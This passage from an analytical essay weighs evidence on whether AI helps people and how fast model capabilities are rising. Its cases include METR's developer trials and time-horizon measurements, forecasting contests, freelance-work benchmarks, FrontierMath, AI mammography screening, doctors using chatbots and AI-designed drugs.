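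Earlier studies had mostly found a speed-up. Becker and colleagues cite experiments on artificial tasks in which AI cut the time by 56% and by 21%, and studies of real work in which output rose by 14% to 51%. They had doubts about both kinds. The artificial tasks were often simple and similar to code in the models' training data. The studies of real work counted things like lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes that other developers review before accepting, or "merging", them), and AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Their own study avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before the coin flip. The early evidence on programming was many positive results of uneven quality and one careful negative result. It fits the first premise of the argument about biology only loosely, because there was no run of null results for later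 models to overturn.

The developers didn't notice the slowdown. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but they believed it had taken about 80. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38%.

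The 19% is more trustworthy than the 20%, although both come from the developers' own reports. It is based on how long each task took, which a person can know fairly well. The 20% also depended on how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which nobody could observe. The developers' mistaken belief that AI was saving them time may help to explain the slowdown. They were free to stop using AI, but would not have known to do so if they didn't realise it was holding them up. Some may also have been happy to take longer if the work felt easier.

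Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five and against six, and were unsure about the other ten. Critics focused on the developers' inexperience with Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, and the only developer with more than about a week of practice was faster with AI. But that was a single developer, and the slowdown persisted when the researchers left out each developer's first several tasks with AI.

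Becker and colleagues said the result did not imply that AI was useless in other realistic settings, because many of the likely causes of the slowdown were specific to experts working on code they knew very well. They also called it a "salient possibility" that future models would speed up developers in this exact setting, and thought that better prompts or software around the existing models might be enough to do so.

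### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, many from smaller and newer projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks, again randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. By then many were using agents such as Claude Code. METR (2026) published the results in February with a warning that they were unreliable.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
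|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means that tasks took less time. Neither of the later speed-ups is statistically significant, but a reversal depends on whether the effect changed, and that change can be significant even if the new effect isn't. For the returning developers, AI multiplied the time by 1.19 in the first trial and later by 0.82. The ratio of the later figure to the earlier one is 0.69, with a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 0.95 by a rough calculation on a logarithmic scale. So the effect of AI probably did improve, by anything from a trivial amount to a halving of the time.

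That calculation treats the two estimates as independent and ignores the six developers who didn't come back. It also can't show why the effect improved, because the models were better, the tools had changed from an editor to agents, and the developers had more practice. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the trial gave only very weak evidence of how much.

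### How a useful tool spoils its own trial

METR's main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

An invented example shows why this hides a speed-up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 75% on the other four. With AI, the whole list takes

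6 × 1.9 + 4 × 0.5 = 13.4 hours

instead of 20, a saving of 33%. But the developer can't face doing the last four by hand and submits only the other six. The researchers flip their coin for each of those, compare the times correctly and report a saving of 5%. The coin flip makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but has no effect on which tasks get there.

The measured speed-up also shrinks if the developers who gain most from AI refuse to take part, because the average then comes from those who gain less. Others take part but abandon tasks that they are randomly assigned to do without AI. If they abandon the slowest ones, the average time without AI falls, and so does AI's measured advantage. One developer in METR's trial finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

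A pay cut made this worse. METR had lowered pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers received less compensation for working without a tool that saved them time. Some of the refusals may therefore reflect the lower pay rather than better models, although METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause.

Agents also made time harder to measure. While an agent worked on one task, developers often worked on another, and some found it hard to say how long the first had taken. If they counted the time spent waiting, AI would have looked slower than it was. Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. For example, some developers said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI.

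The argument that the missing tasks bias the result downwards assumes that developers can tell, at least roughly, where AI helps most. They withheld the tasks on which they believed it would help most, but the first trial had shown how wrong their beliefs could be. If those beliefs were unrelated to the real benefit, withholding the tasks would cause no bias.

An independent reanalysis of METR's released data suggests that developers' predictions of how much time AI would save were somewhat informative. AI cut the time by about 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. It saved about 6% across the whole sample, and about 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of all developers and tasks were missing from the sample, and the missing ones resembled the most favourable ones in it, the overall saving would be around 20%. This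 figure is only an illustration, because the one-hour cut-off was chosen partly for the large difference it gave, the estimates have no confidence intervals, and the tasks that people withheld could be better suited to AI than any in the sample.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It adds that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But that minority includes the heaviest users of AI, who matter most for forecasting.

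### Asking people, and counting their output

Surveys avoid the problem because nobody has to give up AI to take part. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and founders, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked about value, because people may use AI for things that were not worth doing before, such as an elaborate dashboard for a project that hardly needs one. The median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

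Working three times as fast means spending 67% less time on a task, far more than the 18% reduction in the trial. Some of the gap could be real, since the survey covered later models and included the kind of people who would have refused to join the trial. But there are good reasons to discount the answers. People in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of those METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

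METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew about the first trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking that this made their estimates more accurate, though it may have made them too cautious. The median respondent recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people, so both results could be right, but the survey alone isn't enough to confirm the recalled gain.

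Another approach is to count what people produce. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company began rolling out Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar agent. Engineers who adopted an agent merged an estimated 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted for all four months of the study. If the pull requests stayed the same size and the engineers worked the same hours, each pull request took about 19% less time.

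That is close to METR's 18%, but mostly by coincidence. Microsoft's engineers already had AI for completing code and answering questions, so the study measured what agents added to older AI tools. The engineers also chose whether to adopt the agents, and comparisons of this kind can never fully remove the differences between adopters and non-adopters. A rise in pull requests is also not the same as a rise in useful work, an objection METR had made to earlier studies and one that Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge.

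These studies are hard to combine because they measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review of research on coding assistants and productivity, found 187 different measures, with a typical study using five. It concludes that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer that holds everywhere.

### A trial with no one left out of AI

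METR considered several ways to fix its design. More people might agree to work without AI if trials were shorter and paid more. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from withholding individual tasks, but more would refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power. Giving everyone the same task would also prevent withholding, but the trial would be less realistic.

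The organisation tried the last of these in a pilot, which Bravansky and Mahamud describe in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

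Everyone in this trial could use AI, which removes the main reason to refuse to take part. But the 1.8-fold gain is therefore relative to an older model, not to working by hand. In principle, researchers could run such a comparison for each new generation and multiply the results, so two successive 1.8-fold gains would make a 3.2-fold gain. To get the total benefit of AI, they would still need one comparison in which some people had no AI, and the best available figure for that comes from METR's troubled follow-up. The gains also might not multiply so neatly on other tasks, because the task in this trial, making a script run faster, gives quick, clear feedback, which suits current models well.

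### What models can do alone

The picture is much clearer for models working by themselves. METR tracks this with time horizons, the measure that AISI also uses for hacking, but usually sets the bar at 50% success instead of AISI's 80%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation uses mostly software tasks and finds the horizon by fitting a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a skilled professional needs. In simplified form the curve is

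p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *k* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model is often several times faster. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

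| When METR published the estimate | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours, on a new set of tasks |

By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. In January METR (2026) revised its task set and estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, but noted that the latest models failed only a few of the new tasks. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

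Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who knew the data well and now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought this was much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January prediction, but it comes from harder tasks, so it doesn't settle whether that prediction was right.

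The November estimates come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. An increase from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than their estimate, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

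This trend depends partly on how METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily each time the human time doubles. The finding therefore weakens comparisons with the early years of the trend, but matters less for progress since March 2025, when the time horizon was already about an hour.

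The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, recalculated the horizons to allow for this. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the normal variation between people, could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most human times in the November set are estimates, not measurements.

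### Real work is harder than the tests

Even a perfectly measured horizon would apply only to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also improved at designing evaluations, where METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier clearly below it.

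*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader criticism, using data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks from their own staff. At 80% reliability, the time horizons on these tasks were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam calculates that METR's trend implies horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and says the gap is growing.

The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Naam inferred these models' horizons from their scores on a general index of AI ability, not from METR's measurements. An 80% bar is also very sensitive to tasks that a model can't complete for reasons other than length, such as missing information. If 15% of tasks are impossible for everyone, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Still, other evidence supports a gap. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none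 met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

The difference between tests and real work also helps reconcile METR's two findings from early 2025, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do about half of METR's hour-long tasks alone and that developers were slower when they used it. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the code. The developers in the trial had years of knowledge that the model lacked, and their tasks took even them two hours on average. A model that did well on METR's tasks could therefore be of little help to them.

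Since then, capability has risen so much that the increase is clear despite these uncertainties. Even if the November horizon were 2.3 times too long, it would still be about 12 hours, compared with one hour in March 2025. The evidence on uplift is much weaker, because a growing number of programmers won't work without AI, which leaves fewer people for the control group. Programming is therefore a good precedent for a rapid rise in what models can do alone, but not for how quickly that rise turns into measured help for people. If the people who found AI most useful refused to take part in a recent trial, a small or uncertain effect in that trial is weak evidence that AI is of little use.

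## Forecasting, freelance work, mathematics and medicine

The clearest change in hacking and programming was in what models could do alone. The same was largely true of forecasting, freelance work and mathematics between 2023 and 2026. Medicine has a longer and more mixed record, but it includes trials of AI helping trained people, which hacking and programming mostly lack.

### Forecasting

Forecasters assign probabilities to future events, such as election results or a carmaker's quarterly deliveries, and score well if they gave high probabilities to the outcomes that occurred. Early language models were bad at this. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023), Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in a public tournament. Its forecasts were significantly less accurate than the median human forecast, and not significantly better than answering 50% to every question.

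The forecasting website Metaculus has since run a series of contests between people and bots (forecasting systems built on language models). Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, answer about a hundred of the bots' questions. Metaculus picks the ten best bots based on questions the professionals don't answer, so a bot can't make the team by getting lucky on the professionals' questions. It then combines each team's answers, for example by taking the median on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

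As *FutureEval Spring Results* explains, when an event happens the bots score

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots averaged about −20 in the spring of 2025, which is the score they would get if the professionals gave the event 61% and the bots gave it 50%.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
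|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to +2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to +6 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is a rough calculation from the p-value given there. The improvement of about 19 points (interval roughly 9 to 28) between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The further improvement by summer could easily be due to chance.

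In this contest, a finding of "no significant difference" favors AI, so it can also mislead by suggesting that AI has caught up when it hasn't. The professionals' lead in late 2024 was not statistically significant, yet the bots clearly lost the next two contests. The 2026 results are stronger evidence of a tie because the gap is much smaller and the intervals are narrower, but the summer result is still compatible with a lead of several points for either side.

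The professionals tied with a select team of bots, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually that season, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

This is close to a repeat of the same test, though the questions changed each season and the bots' makers could change both the model and the software around it. The software seems to have mattered a lot. Metaculus also enters simple bots that search the news and answer a standard prompt. The best of these came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026, as other people's bots got better at research and at combining several forecasts.

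The Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, shows the same thing. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a simple bot came 37th of the 51 people and bots who answered most of the questions in summer 2025, and another came 33rd of 54 in spring 2026. These bots' results showed little progress, but in September 2026 other AI systems took the top two places in the Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that no AI had won it before.

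A separate test gave a similar but more disputable result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute had last asked the superforecasters for predictions in 2024, and it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering different questions two years later.

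Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. ForecastBench shows that price to the systems. *The copier line*, a critical analysis, found that none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark had demonstrably beaten the price, and that 442 had done worse. So a system could match the superforecasters by staying close to the market price. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, made a related objection in *Not So Fast*, and added that Metaculus's professionals had led the models "by a large margin". That was true in mid-2025, but the margin had nearly disappeared by spring 2026.

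The objection about prices applies less to questions built from data such as economic statistics, on which AI systems had already matched superforecasters in May. But those questions favor systems that can look up a lot of data quickly. Metaculus's contest between AI systems and professional forecasters is better evidence because both teams answer the same questions in the same season.

Expert opinion changed in line with the measurements. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that this was probably true at the time, but that AI was now close to human performance. Other kinds of forecasting remain largely untested. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of conditional questions,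 which are about how one event would change the chances of another.

### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects, including work in architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety created it with the company Scale AI. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Scale AI says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and costs $200.

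An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work on the same brief, and pass it only if they judge it at least as good. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* presented this as a correction to exaggerated claims about AI, and noted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1% and GPT-5 1.7%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. On a set of 240 projects, the best agent went from 6 passes to about 99 in 13 months.

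This is the clearest example outside hacking of newer models being run on the same test as older ones, although the agents' software also improved. Evaluators' standards could have drifted, but that is unlikely to have produced a sixteenfold rise.

AI's ability probably rose less abruptly than the scores did, because one failed step can ruin a long project. If every project had ten equally hard steps, the success rate on each step would have risen from 69% to 92%.

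For the same reason, it is hard to tell how bad the remaining 59% are. An animation with one wrong scene fails, and so does an empty file. Mazeika and colleagues found both kinds of failure when they introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Nearly half of the rejected work was poor quality, more than a third was incomplete, and about a sixth had corrupted or unusable files. A professional could have finished some of it in an hour but would have had to start again on the rest.

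The automation rate therefore doesn't measure how much time an agent would save a freelancer. The saving could be larger than 41% if most of the failures are nearly right, or smaller if checking and repairing them takes a long time. It also depends on who checks the work. An experienced designer can tell a good drawing from a bad one, but a client who can't won't know which of the agent's projects are in the 41%. A novice who relies on a model for unfamiliar work has the same problem.

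### Mathematics

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of original research-level problems, in late 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check. In the launch paper, *FrontierMath* (2024), Glazer, Erdil and colleagues reported that the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a much harder set of about fifty problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%. A second run also solved six, but not the same six, so any one score depends partly on luck. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15, or 31%, by January 2026.

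OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions, but the results don't suggest that its models trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen.

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so such errors make models look weaker than they are. But they can't explain the first scores, because more than half of the problems were sound, and a model that could have solved those would have scored far above 2%. Scores from before and after the update can't safely be compared.

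FrontierMath also doesn't require a proof, so a model can sometimes reach the right number by spotting a pattern or making a lucky guess, without showing why it is right, which a mathematician has to do. First Proof, a test run by leading mathematicians on problems that had not appeared before, addressed this weakness. The best model got 6 out of 10 in June 2026. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that this fell short of top human expertise. In Scientific American, Howlett described language models as useful but deeply flawed assistants for mathematical research.

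Models have also solved open problems in mathematics. In August 2026, de Neufville cited their ability to solve important ones as a reason for changing his mind about AI forecasting.

FrontierMath is another case in which the same test was repeated, at least up to the June corrections. Solving an open problem is stronger evidence of AI's ability than a benchmark score, because the model can't have learned the answer in training. But mathematics is unusually favourable to models, since a system can try thousands of ideas without equipment or materials, and a computer can check formal proofs.

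### Computer-aided mammography

The oldest reversal in these fields took almost twenty years. In the late 1990s, American clinics began using computer-aided detection to help radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays). The software marked suspicious spots, mostly by looking for features engineers had chosen, and the radiologist decided what to do about them.

Large studies found that computer-aided detection didn't improve mammogram screening. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 American centres, some of which adopted the software during the study, and analysed more than 429,000 mammograms. At the centres that adopted it, the share of women without cancer who correctly got the all-clear fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The increase in the share of cancers found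 was not statistically significant.

Eight years later, the software had improved and clinics had moved from film to digital images, but the results were similar. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman, Wellman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. Neither study randomly assigned women to be screened with or without the software, so clinics that used it may have differed in other ways. But both studies were too large for anyone to dismiss their results as small-sample noise.

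*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the later result, from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. An AI trained on a large collection of past mammograms gave each woman's images a cancer risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, guided by the AI's marks. In the control group, two radiologists read all the images, as is normal in Sweden.

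Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that it cut the number of readings by 44%. The percentages come from

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers),

where interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. The AI group had 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers, and the control group had 262 and 93.

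Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have risen to 78%. The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers found may have been so slow-growing that they would never have harmed anyone, so a clear fall in interval cancers would have been better evidence that AI caught dangerous tumours earlier. Still, screening with AI did at least as well as the usual method with much less work, which was never true of the older software.

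The reversal came from a new test of the same broad question, in which almost everything had changed. The new software learned from examples, whereas the old software was built around hand-chosen features. It sorted the images as well as marking them, and it was compared with two radiologists instead of one. The American studies were right about the software they examined, and small improvements to that software did not reverse their findings. Mammography therefore supports the idea that an early failure can give way to success, but it gives little reason to expect this within a year or two. Nineteen years passed between the first American study and the full Swedish results.

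### Doctors with language models

Trials of doctors using chatbots are the closest match in this group to the laboratory trial in biology, because they measure whether a model improves its user's work. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written descriptions of real patients and asked them to explain their diagnoses. They randomly assigned half of the doctors to use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources.

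The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to +8. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher on the same cases than the doctors who didn't have it, with an interval from 2 to 30.

The model could do the task well, but the doctors using it got little of the benefit, so this null result had more to do with how the doctors and the model worked together than with the model's ability. Goh and colleagues had not trained the doctors to use the model, and suggested that training in writing prompts might help. Doctors can also reject a correct suggestion because it conflicts with their first impression.

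A second trial by much the same team found a clear benefit with the same model. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors what they would do next for a patient, such as which test to order or how to discuss a result. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case.

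The two studies used the same model on different tasks. The later gain of 6.5 points lies inside the first trial's interval of −4 to +8, so the first trial could have missed a benefit of that size. The later result therefore does not show a newer model overturning an earlier failure.

Later trials changed how doctors worked with the model. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues built a version of GPT that gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's, and set out where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 85% accuracy if they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% if they gave their own first, and 75% if they had ordinary reference sources instead of the AI. In Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave about 60 doctors roughly 20 hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned half to work with GPT-4o. The doctors with GPT-4o scored about 71%,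 and the others about 43%.

These trials differed in their cases, doctors and scoring, so it is impossible to say how much of the larger gain in Pakistan came from the training. All of the doctors in that trial were trained, including those who then worked without the model. But together the results suggest that the weak finding of 2024 depended heavily on the conditions in which doctors used the model, and that some of the benefit was available without a better model.

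All four trials used written cases, which leave out examining the patient, noticing what the patient hasn't mentioned and getting the treatment carried out. The best large test in ordinary practice is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), which covered 39,849 visits at 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. A tool built on an OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes as they worked and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

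When the clinics followed up, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a real reduction in errors would be hard to detect from these reports.

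## Areas where weak early results have lasted

Hacking, programming, forecasting, freelance work and mathematics come to mind as examples of AI overcoming early failure partly because the change made news, so they are poor evidence of how common such changes are.

### How selection distorts the count

Suppose early studies found AI of little use in 40 fields, and later studies reversed that finding in 10 of them. If writers cover nine of the 10 reversals but only three of the 30 fields where nothing changed, nine of the 12 published cases will be reversals. Someone relying on those cases would estimate a reversal rate of 75%, when the true rate is 25%.

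This distortion is called selection bias, and its size follows a simple rule:

odds of reversal on the list = true odds × *r*,

where *r* is how many times likelier a reversed field is to get onto the list than an unreversed one. In the invented example *r* is 9, which turns true odds of 1 to 3 into apparent odds of 3 to 1. If *r* were 3, the same list of twelve would imply that half of all fields reverse. Nobody knows *r* for AI, so a list of reversals is compatible with very different underlying rates. Sceptics who list only AI's disappointments have the same problem in the other direction.

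A fairer rule is to include every field where an early measurement showed little or no help from AI and there is at least one later measurement, whatever it found. Ideally, someone would pick a date, list all the weak results published by then, and track what later studies found for each.

Even this rule leaves some bias, which makes reversals look more common than they are. Researchers are more likely to repeat a test when they suspect the answer has changed. People who design benchmarks also prefer tasks slightly beyond current models, since a test on which every model scores zero for a decade is little use to them.

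Lists of AI's failures also go out of date. Freelance work would have been a good example in late 2025, but scores have risen since then and it no longer qualifies. AI-designed medicines and general-purpose robots still seem to qualify. AI's effects on elections and on the productivity of whole economies are a different sort of case, though they look similar at first.

### Medicines designed with AI

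Phase 1 trials check whether a new drug is safe in a small group of people, and Phase 2 trials test whether it seems to work in patients. Santoro (2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis in which AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase 1 80% to 90% of the time, compared with a historical norm of about half. In Phase 2 they succeeded about 40% of the time, which is ordinary for the industry.

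Santoro's explanation is that a drug can fail because the molecule is wrong or because the biological idea behind it is wrong. Designing a molecule is a problem of chemistry and physics, with firm rules and plenty of data. Predicting whether blocking a protein will change the course of a disease requires an understanding of human biology that nobody has, and the data are sparse and noisy. AI has become good at designing molecules but has so far done little to improve these predictions.

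The numbers behind this are small. *Redefining drug discovery*, a review of AI in cancer research, reports that 21 of the 24 molecules that had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023 were successful. The 95% confidence interval for that success rate runs from about 68% to 97%, which is entirely above the historical range of 40% to 65% that the review gives. But according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), America's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, which is inside the interval. So it isn't certain that AI has an advantage even in Phase 1.

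The choice of projects may also explain some of the advantage. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes work on well-established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If so, some of the Phase 1 successes would have happened without AI.

Even fewer molecules had finished Phase 2, so a comparison there would ordinarily find no detectable difference and have a wide confidence interval. If ten had finished and four had succeeded, for example, the interval for the success rate would run from 12% to 74%. AI could have raised the Phase 2 success rate by half without anyone being able to tell. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* also warns that the molecules were not a random sample.

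*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reported in September 2026 on a paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery that called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". The paper found that AI-derived drugs still face the same bottleneck in Phase 2 as other drugs. This is the most recent overall assessment, but it doesn't include a new success rate to compare with the old one. Much of the other commentary from 2026 repeats the Boston Consulting Group figures for the same two dozen molecules, so it doesn't provide a separate measurement.

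Results for individual drugs are mixed. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the most relevant because AI helped choose its biological target as well as design the molecule. It improved lung function in a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients with a deadly lung disease, and the trade publication PharmaVoice reports that it is moving into a 52-week Phase 3 trial in China. However, Recursion dropped its lead AI-discovered drug in 2025 when early signs of benefit did not last, and Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS never got beyond Phase 1.

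The psoriasis drug zasocitinib comes closest to a reversal. In a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, against 14% for a rival drug, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA expects to decide on it in mid-March 2027. But people dispute whether AI discovered it. AIAIAI.FYI notes that its original developer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and that there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered. Even if zasocitinib qualifies, conventional drugs also succeed in Phase 3 fairly often, so one success is weak evidence that AI has improved the odds.

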